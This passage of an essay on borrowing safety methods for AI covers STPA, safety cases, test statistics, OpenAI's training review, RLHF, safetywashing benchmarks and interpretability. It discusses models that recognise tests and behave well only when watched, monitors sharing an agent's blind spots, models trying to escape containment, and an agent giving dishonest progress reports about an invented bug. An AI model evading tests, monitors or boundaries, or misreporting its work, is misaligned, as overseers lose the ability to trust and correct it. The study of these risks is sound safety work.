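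Researchers have only recently started to apply STPA to frontier AI, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) notes, so there is little evidence yet of how well it prevents accidents there. That paper proposes a constraint that safeguards must always match or exceed the model's actual capabilities and autonomy. Enforcing this constraint requires knowing what the model can do, and the first *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) found that developers and researchers still struggle to estimate this reliably.

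STPA also relies on people to think of dangerous actions in advance. Analysts can examine every command in a release program because there are only a few, but they can't examine every action open to an agent that can write any program. A very capable agent may find an action they missed. Even a good analysis lists scenarios without showing how often each will happen.

### Dobbe's criticism of technical AI safety

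Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology thinks AI safety researchers concentrate too much on the model. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the first *International AI Safety Report*, written by 96 experts. The report dealt mainly with technical ways to reduce risk. It recommended system safety approaches in its section on managing risk but, Dobbe points out, left them out of its executive summary.

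Dobbe argues that only a whole system can be safe or unsafe, and that the system includes its operators, its users and the organisations around it. He objects to treating a reliable model as a safe one. A coding agent could follow every instruction correctly and still expose customers' data, if an engineer asked for a feature without realising what it would reveal. He attributes the narrow focus on models partly to researchers' backgrounds in computer science and software engineering, where people naturally turn to technical tools. He even calls "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. One possible reason comes from STPA, in which analysts can't identify a system's hazards without knowing what people will use it for.

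He has a strong case for the systems people use today. If the shop's agent has no access to customer records, it can't leak them, however badly its developer trained it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a similar change to the company's research systems, where frontier models now train without live internet access.

But how well such controls work depends partly on the model. OpenAI has its strongest models repeatedly try to escape the new boundaries, because a later model may escape a boundary that contained an earlier one. It also expects alignment to matter more as models gain broader access, and an agent with no access is of little use to the shop. So Dobbe gives good reasons to hire more people who study organisations and controls, but weaker reasons to reduce research on models.

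### Claim, argument and evidence

Engineers use STPA to find dangers, and they write a safety case to convince others that they have dealt with those dangers. Anthropic uses the UK AI Security Institute's definition, in which a safety case applies to a particular use in a particular environment. A safety case consists of a claim, evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two.

For the shop, the claim might be that the agent causes a serious loss in no more than one task in 10,000. The evidence might be trials in which one update in 1,000 exposed private data, and drills in which a monitoring system caught nine in ten planted faults in time. The argument is that if one update in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor misses a tenth of those, customers will suffer a loss in one task in 10,000.

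This argument has a gap, because it assumes the monitor catches the agent's own faults as well as it catches planted ones. If the agent and the monitor are versions of the same model, they may have the same blind spots, and the monitor could miss almost every fault the agent makes. The loss rate would then be close to one in 1,000, even though both pieces of evidence were accurate. A written argument makes gaps like this easier for critics to find.

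Anthropic thinks that a mathematical guarantee of safety is probably infeasible, but that a safety case should ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It has published only sketches of such cases, and says a full one could easily run to hundreds of pages. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say the debate over safety cases for frontier AI is still at an early stage, although other safety-critical industries have used them for much longer.

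*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that frontier developers should explain why they think their systems are safe enough, but it doesn't include businesses that build products on those systems. This would leave the shop's case incomplete, because the developer doesn't know which permissions the shop has granted the model, and the shop knows little about how the model was trained.

Evidence from one setting can also mislead in another. Kroll and colleagues report that Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX by pointing to its success in a military tanker. The subsystem worked differently in the MAX, nobody told the pilots about the important differences, and a series of fatal accidents followed.

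### How much testing can prove

Nuclear power and aviation also use numerical limits on risk. In civil aviation, a common target is less than one catastrophic failure of a given kind per billion flight hours. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes a proposal to apply the nuclear principle of "affirmative safety" to AI, which would require developers to show that certain risks were below limits fixed in advance.

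They could rarely show this by testing alone. Suppose an agent fails each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent. The probability of n tasks without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To get a 95 per cent upper bound on p, testers find the value for which this probability is 5 per cent, since any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small p the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p. The bound is therefore

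p ≈ 3/n

The agent must complete 30,000 tasks without a failure to show a failure rate below one in 10,000 tasks. It must run for 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years, to show a rate below one in a billion hours. A million copies running at once could finish in about four months, but if each hour cost $1, the test would cost $3 billion, more than donors expected to give to the whole AI safety field in 2026.

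A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 tasks instead of 30,000. If the developer retrained the model to remove the fault, the testers would have to start again because they would be testing a new model. Even an agent that fails on average once in 30,000 tasks, a third of the target rate, has only a 37 per cent chance of passing the test by completing 30,000 tasks without a failure.

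The formula also assumes that the trials are a random sample of the tasks the agent will do in practice. Suppose 1 per cent of the shop's real tasks involve moving customer records, the agent fails one in ten of those, and the trials include none of them. The real failure rate is then at least one in 1,000, ten times the target, no matter how many trials the agent completes. The first *International AI Safety Report* found that existing assessments often miss hazards "because test conditions differ from the real world".

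The problem is worse if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises 99 per cent of tests and always behaves well in those, only 300 of 30,000 clean trials provide evidence of how it behaves in use. Those 300 can show only that it fails less than once in 100 tasks. If the model recognises every test, more trials don't help.

Engineers can sometimes avoid billions of hours of testing by combining evidence about separate parts. If an accident requires three independent parts to fail in the same hour, and each fails in one hour out of 1,000, the accident will happen in one hour out of a billion. But three copies of an AI model would share many of the same faults, so multiplying their failure rates would greatly understate the risk. Kroll and colleagues warn that organisations in older industries have made a similar mistake by multiplying probabilities they had only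 assumed, then ignoring the risk because the result was small.

### OpenAI's call for safety cases

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In August, the company had kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered more evidence of alignment. OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

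*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, describes the proposed review. After the training team finishes its safety case, someone from another team looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. The run also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

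The dissent report is a sensible safeguard, because people who want to continue a training run may look mainly for evidence that it is safe. The guidelines also call for developers to track how often models recognise tests and to set levels at which they would stop, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. But the September guidelines covered only reinforcement learning, not how people use the model afterwards. By November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to use by employees, and again before public release.

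The plan's weakness is that the people who can stop a run work for the company that wants to finish it. OpenAI would consider safety in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible, which helps, but those leaders also have reasons to avoid delays. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wasn't sure the plan would be enough, though he thought it would be far better than existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full.

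OpenAI has since proposed that companies prove their safeguards are adequate before a model passes a set level of capability, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). The proposal would use a model's abilities to decide when more evidence is needed, whereas aviation's numerical target limits how often a catastrophe may happen.

OpenAI wants to measure those abilities partly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist admits that perplexity scores from different laboratories are hard to compare and don't reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's scores because they come from its internal code. The proposal also leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits.

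### Whether AI safety is a branch of engineering

Some researchers see AI safety as a continuation of older safety work. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched two research databases in November 2023 and found 2,666 papers. They added 117 more by following citations from 11 influential papers, and kept 383 of the total after screening. They found four clusters of terms in the titles and abstracts, and a parallel for each cluster in an older field.

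The largest cluster of AI safety research covers trust, accountability and effects on people, which the paper compares with the aims of aviation and medical safety. Another covers learning agents that must stay within set limits, a problem close to control theory. Work on classifiers that cope with noisy data resembles reliability engineering, and work on attacks and defences resembles cybersecurity.

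The review shows that a lot of practical safety research has little to do with human extinction. It is weaker evidence that engineers' methods will work for AI, because two fields can both study robustness and still need different ways to achieve it. The search used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", which may help explain why noisy data was the most common risk in the sample. The researchers also excluded papers on a single application unless they offered broader lessons, although system safety engineers think safety depends heavily on the application.

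The review is also out of date. About nine-tenths of the narrowly defined safety papers published at the three machine learning conferences since 2019 appeared after 2023. Many of these concern highly capable models, for which the comparison with older engineering is most doubtful.

The first *International AI Safety Report* partly supports the view that AI safety can build on existing safety engineering. It describes system safety as a way to control hazards throughout a system's life, and applies this to the software, hardware, organisations and people involved in general-purpose AI. But it finds that technical methods for AI lack the quantitative risk estimates available in other safety-critical fields.

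In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to treating the field as a branch of safety engineering. They would count any research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems as AI safety. This includes work on bias, surveillance and economic harm, which people in the field often treat as marginal, as well as philosophical work on future systems. They argue that the field's boundary matters because it affects research priorities and which experts take part in political discussions. They want people to judge each effort to prevent harm on its merits.

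STPA seems to avoid this objection only in part. A loss can be anything that a stakeholder finds unacceptable, including a loss of privacy, but under the handbook's rules a hazard can't be a state the system must normally be in to do its job. "Aircraft in flight" is therefore not a hazard, even though flying can lead to a crash. Suppose a government buys an AI system to identify people at protests. Engineers who followed this rule could list false identifications as a hazard, but not correct ones, because those are the system's purpose, even though a protester may object to them most.

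Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition of AI safety includes research on whether anyone should build such a system, but a hazard analysis starts after someone has decided to build it. A strict engineering definition could also exclude work on catastrophic risk. Kroll and colleagues, who argue for system safety, reject questions about risks from hypothetical future AI. Those risks are the main reason many people in the field work on AI safety.

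Although the objection is a good reason not to define the whole field by its engineering methods, the shop can still use STPA to look for ways its agent might expose customers' data.

### The nuclear analogy

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the history of nuclear technology. The comparison seems to fit best for domestic safety regulation, where many proposals resemble the rules for nuclear power. These proposals include limits on acceptable risk, a single outside regulator with a clear mandate, checks from development to deployment, and compulsory insurance for operators.

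The comparison with nuclear technology works less well for controlling dangerous materials. Advanced chips, like uranium, are physical objects with few suppliers, so governments may be able to restrict access to them. But chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect. A thief who copies a trained model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, gets the finished product without having to train it, and nuclear technology has no close equivalent. AI is also developing faster than nuclear technology did, private companies play a much larger part, and governments agree less about the danger than they did after Hiroshima.

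Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. In one of the works Hatz reviews, Toby Ord studied how Soviet spies obtained atomic bomb secrets from the Manhattan Project. He concluded that AI developers shouldn't postpone safety research until just before they build powerful systems, because their secrets would leak and rivals would leave them little time. In another work's model of a technology race, investment in safety can increase risk if it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

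The review can't show how often the nuclear analogy misleads people. Hatz included only works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear domain, and left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging enough with a nuclear case or theory. These criteria probably favour authors who found the comparison useful.

### What the older fields had

Aviation and nuclear power had accident records, designs that stayed the same for years, and regulators with inspectors. AI safety is too small a field to copy all of this quickly, but it may not need all of it.

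Accident records require relatively few resources, because a few people can investigate an incident and every developer can use what they learn. OpenAI's guidelines call for storing agents' activity records so that nobody can alter them, and for publishing the results of investigations into serious incidents. One author in Hatz's review suggests that developers decide in advance which events they must report, so that a company can't reclassify an embarrassing incident as minor.

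For catastrophic risks, these records would have to consist mostly of near misses. Records also help only if people act on them. Kroll and colleagues note that in the 1980s, operators and regulators discounted incidents with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that killed several patients, because they were too confident in its design.

AI safety researchers will have to work without stable designs. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, about a month after GPT-6 Astra, so 30,000 clean trials could be out of date before anyone had finished checking them. But some controls around a model can stay the same for longer. The shop could keep the same release program through several changes of agent, and evidence that the program rejects untested code would still be useful. A safety case should rely on such controls where possible, though engineers must retest them whenever a new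 model might be better at getting around them.

Inspectors are harder to replace. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the conditions for the outside assessors who began work at OpenAI in November. Apollo Research will have six people there for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement falls short of OpenAI's earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

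These assessors can report a problem, but they have no equivalent of an aviation regulator's power to ground an aircraft. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a standards body by early 2027. It could make their rules more consistent, but it wouldn't be an independent regulator because the companies would run it.

The field could supply some inspectors. If four organisations each placed six people in each of four companies, they would need 96 people, about 16 per cent of the technical staff in McAleese's count. Many would have to leave other safety research, and governments would still have to give them the power to stop a training run. Governments could also recruit people from aviation and nuclear regulators, who know how to question a safety case, and pair them with AI researchers who know how a model might deceive its testers.

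## Borrowing from machine learning and neuroscience

AI safety has probably borrowed more from machine learning than from any other field. Machine learning researchers measure progress with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks used to score models. A student with a new idea can download a model, some shared code and a benchmark, and find out within days whether the idea raises the score. Reviewers can then compare the result with earlier ones. This helps explain the rapid growth in safety papers from people outside the safety organisations.

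But the same methods can also make AI systems more capable, and safety researchers have argued about this cost for years, especially over RLHF.

### RLHF

RLHF relies on a second model, called the reward model, which learns from people's choices between pairs of answers and gives each answer a score. In the usual version, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores, d:

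P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

If answer A scores 2 points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that people will choose A about 88 per cent of the time. The reward model scores the answers during training, so people don't have to judge every one, which makes the method affordable.

The reward model is a stand-in for human judgement, so Goodhart's law applies to it. OpenAI once over-trained a model on a reward for positive sentiment, and the model wrote about wedding parties whatever the prompt. People may also prefer a wrong answer that sounds convincing, and RLHF then trains the model to give such answers.

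Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020, wanted to use it as a first step towards harder alignment problems. Christiano (2023) recalled in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* that most researchers he talked to thought training on human judgements would cost too much. He first considered computer-generated judgements, but Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, persuaded him to use human ones from the start. Once the basic method worked, researchers could study what to do when people can't tell whether an answer is right.

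An OpenAI team finished its first RLHF project on language models in 2019, and others later adapted the method for products. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

Christiano doubted that RLHF deserved much of the credit for ChatGPT. He thought OpenAI could have built a similar product by training the model to imitate good conversations, and that ChatGPT succeeded because it was easy to use and people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He also thought companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it was valuable to them. He guessed that his own work at OpenAI had made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

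Christiano also argued that holding RLHF back could have been harmful, because people would have underestimated AI systems for longer and progress might have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Some researchers worried that RLHF hides a model's faults without removing them. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF, and that if it hadn't been available, companies would have hidden many of the same faults with cruder fixes.

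One critic, replying to Christiano's post, thought that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic estimated that ChatGPT had led to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano found this unreasonable until the critic explained that it was out of a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. He then accepted that ChatGPT might have raised investment by 2 to 5 per cent. He guessed that its release had brought powerful AI forward by one to four weeks, while the critic estimated 8 to 16 weeks.

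Microsoft's Bing chatbot became notorious for aggressive replies in early 2023, and outsiders suspected that Microsoft had trained it without RLHF. The critic took this as evidence that a chatbot needed RLHF to be a viable product. Another reader thought Microsoft had trained it badly, because older models without RLHF repeated themselves less than Bing did. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, so the case was weak evidence for either explanation.

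A different critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF had either achieved little for safety, because others would soon have developed it anyway, or advanced capability, because they wouldn't have. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters in itself. If his team brought RLHF forward by a year, safety researchers had an extra year to study how it fails, but companies also had an extra year to sell products that used it. Whether that was worthwhile depends on how much the researchers learned in that year, which neither side tried to measure.

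The estimates in weeks are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work, but he and his critics agreed that RLHF makes models more useful.

### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Richard Ren and colleagues looked for a similar overlap between safety and capability in benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They put the scores on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum on which the models differed most. This sum captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the scores, so they used it as a measure of general capability. A small Qwen model scored −7.56 and a large Mixtral model 4.85.

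They then compared each safety benchmark's ranking of the models with the ranking by general capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two rankings are identical, and −100 per cent means one is the reverse of the other. They also compared the safety rankings with training compute for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
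|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding of long texts, used in scalable oversight | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Quality of conversation, used for alignment | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used in scalable oversight | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users' preferences between two models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
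| Discrim-Eval | Discrimination in decisions about people | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Social stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Bias when the facts are unclear | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Ruthless behaviour in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% | −66.8% |

The average correlation between capability benchmarks was 67.5 per cent. The first five benchmarks in the table correlated more strongly than that with general capability, so a company could have improved its results on all five by training a larger model. The last two rows are more worrying. More capable models knew more about ethics, but they tended to behave more ruthlessly in the games and to agree with users more readily.

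The choice of formula can determine whether a benchmark measures safety. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model answers yes-or-no questions with 50 per cent confidence and is right half the time, while another has 90 per cent confidence and is right nine times in ten. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, is 0.25 for the first and 0.09 for the second because it also improves with accuracy. Across language models, the Brier score had a 95.5 per cent correlation with accuracy, compared with 20.1 per cent for a measure of calibration error alone.

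A warning from a benchmark's designers may not prevent its misuse. The BBQ bias test includes questions whose answers are clear from the text, for comparison with the ambiguous ones. Scores on the clear questions mostly reflect capability, but Ren and colleagues found that Google DeepMind had presented these scores as a measure of safety.

A property can be important even when the correlation is high. If a larger model gives fewer wrong medical answers, patients benefit. But companies were going to build larger models anyway, so a safety researcher who works on the same score may add little. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, since a test that gave random scores would have a low correlation too.

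The correlations also depend on which models the researchers compared. Their sample ranged from very small models to large ones, and capability probably matters less among models of similar ability. All of the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures may not describe current ones. For example, if today's models all score near the maximum on a benchmark, its ranking of them will be mostly noise.

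The study still gives a reason to doubt counts of safety work. In the conference count, 621 of the 2,328 safety papers concerned alignment training or scalable oversight, two areas whose usual benchmarks tracked capability closely. If none of these papers counted as safety, the 2026 share would fall from 8.3 to about 6.1 per cent, assuming the same mix of topics that year. This is an extreme case, because many of the papers probably study problems that larger models won't solve.

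### Neuroscience methods on a computer chip

Interpretability researchers wrote more than a quarter of the conference safety papers. Like neuroscientists, they want to explain behaviour from the activity of a very large number of connected parts. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) tested some of the methods of neuroscience on a system that engineers already understood.

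Jonas and Kording chose the MOS 6502, a processor found in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, traced the connections between its 3,510 transistors and written a simulation of it. Jonas and Kording used the simulation to run the start of Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and treated each game as if it were an animal's behaviour.

Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each of three games still drew its first picture. Disabling any one of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any one of another 186 stopped only one game. Those 186 did simple jobs, such as helping to add two numbers, that the affected game happened to need, but a neuroscientist might wrongly conclude that some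 of them were Donkey Kong transistors.

Other methods were misleading in similar ways. The activity of a few transistors closely followed the brightness of the latest point on the screen, although none of them controlled it directly. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one type. Average activity in different regions of the chip showed rhythms like those in a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. A statistical test for the influence of one region on another found some real connections but missed an obvious one while the chip was running Pitfall.

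These methods found real patterns, but they didn't reveal what computer engineering students learn about the chip, which is that it fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on numbers held in small stores called registers, and then fetches the next one. Jonas and Kording concluded that applying the same methods to more data would not be enough to understand the brain. The lesson has spread to other fields. *A dynamical perspective*, for example, applies it to the control of genes in single cells.

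Jonas and Kording could record and change every transistor in their simulated chip, but this didn't help enough. That weakens the argument that interpretability researchers have a great advantage over neuroscientists because they can read and alter every part of a neural network. Jonas and Kording thought better theories were the most obvious thing that would have helped. Someone who knew that processors contain circuits for addition could have searched for one. Running code that used only one kind of computation at a time would also have helped.

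Researchers who study language models can do this more easily because they can write a question that requires a particular step of reasoning. But nobody designed the network's internal workings, so they have no blueprint to check an explanation against. They have to test it by predicting what a change to the network will do.

### A theory of consciousness applied to language models

In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published an experiment of this kind, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). Its predictions came from global workspace theory, a leading account of how information becomes conscious. The brain controls posture and breathing without a person's awareness, but people can describe a mental image and use it to make plans (Anthropic, *A global workspace in language models*, 2026). According to the theory, information becomes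 accessible in this way when it enters a shared workspace that holds only a little at a time and that many specialised processes can read.

To look for something similar in Anthropic's Claude models, the team developed a tool called the Jacobian lens. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of numbers for every word or part of a word. The model uses the last layer's list to produce its next word. The team calculated how a small change to an earlier layer's list would alter the last layer's lists at the same point in the text and at later points, then averaged the effect over 1,000 prompts. For each word in the model's vocabulary, this gave a pattern of numbers that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later.

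The researchers could then replace one word's pattern with another's and see what changed. The table gives their tests of five predictions.

| What the theory predicts about the workspace | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Its contents can be put into words | After the team replaced "soccer" with "rugby", the model named rugby as the sport it had chosen |
| Its contents can be controlled deliberately | When told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting, the model had a strong pattern for "orange" |
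| Deliberate reasoning uses it | Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 6 instead of 8 after the team replaced "spider" with "ant" |
| Many different processes can use the same contents | Replacing "France" with "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent |
| Automatic processing doesn't need it | Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed which author the model named for a Spanish passage, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish |

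These examples are clearer than the average result. On 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, like the one about the spider, the replacement produced the predicted answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Haiku 4.5. In the wider version of the France test, the replacement worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the team doubled its strength. Most failures came where the original word's pattern was already weak.

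The first result in the table is partly a consequence of the method, because the lens picks out patterns that lead to words. The team therefore also recorded the model's full activity for a concept without the lens, then separated the part made of lens patterns from the rest. The lens part accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation. Replacing it put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent when the team replaced the rest.

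The team also removed the ten strongest patterns at each point in the text. When they did this across a wide band of layers, the model could answer almost no questions with a hidden intermediate step, but it could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Its performance on mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results internally.

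This is better evidence than Jonas and Kording got from disabling transistors. Damage to a chip can stop a game for many reasons, but random damage to a model would rarely make it give an ant's number of legs instead of a spider's. The explanation is still far from complete. The lens patterns account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's activity, and the lens shows which concepts are present but not how the model relates them. On the chip, this would be like finding the wires that carry results between the main parts without knowing how each part computes them.

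### What remains an analogy

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim to have found the brain's workspace in a language model. In global workspace theory, specialised processors compete to put information into the workspace, which sends it back to them through loops. They found no clearly separate processors in the model. Information passes through its layers in one direction, so the sharing they observed happens without loops.

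The theory's neural version also predicts "ignition", in which the brain suddenly settles on one interpretation of an unclear input. The team found something similar when they gave the model an artificial mixture of two country names. Early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but after a little over a third of the layers, the model's activity usually matched one country or the other. They aren't sure that this is the same process as ignition.

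The lens can identify only concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, so "prompt injection" (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model) appears as two separate words. Some of its readings make no sense to the researchers. It also finds little in the first third of the layers, and the researchers don't know whether there is little to find there or the lens misses it.

Global workspace theory is about which information a person can report and use, and people disagree about how that relates to subjective experience. The team takes no position on whether the model has subjective experience. When they removed the strongest patterns, the model described its own stream of consciousness in a flatter, more mechanical way. But its description of how a person felt on opening an unexpected letter changed in the same way. The result is therefore evidence about how the model writes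 about experience, but poor evidence that it has any.

According to Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the company invited several experts to respond to the paper, including Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of the theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) report that they questioned one of the paper's authors over several rounds, and that the paper changed partly in response. This is a useful check, but it isn't a replication. To find out whether the results hold outside Anthropic, other researchers would need to repeat the main tests on models with public weights, where they can apply the lens themselves.

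The borrowed theory has suggested a new way to train models. If a model reasons with the same patterns it uses to produce words, then changing what it would say about a situation should also change how it acts there. The team trained Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles when someone interrupted a task to ask for its reflections, then tested it without interruptions. On 27 tasks in which an AI agent had invented a software bug, the average dishonesty score of the model's progress reports fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly" raised the score to 0.22.

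The lens could also help with models that recognise tests, whose good behaviour in a test is hard to trust. In some safety tests, the team found patterns for "fake" and "fictional" that didn't appear in the model's answers, and removing them sometimes brought out harmful behaviour the model had not shown before. These uses are directly relevant to safety, but the team describes the training technique as general-purpose, and a company could presumably use it to teach a model to check its calculations or plan further ahead. If it works for that, capability researchers will adopt it too, as they did RLHF.
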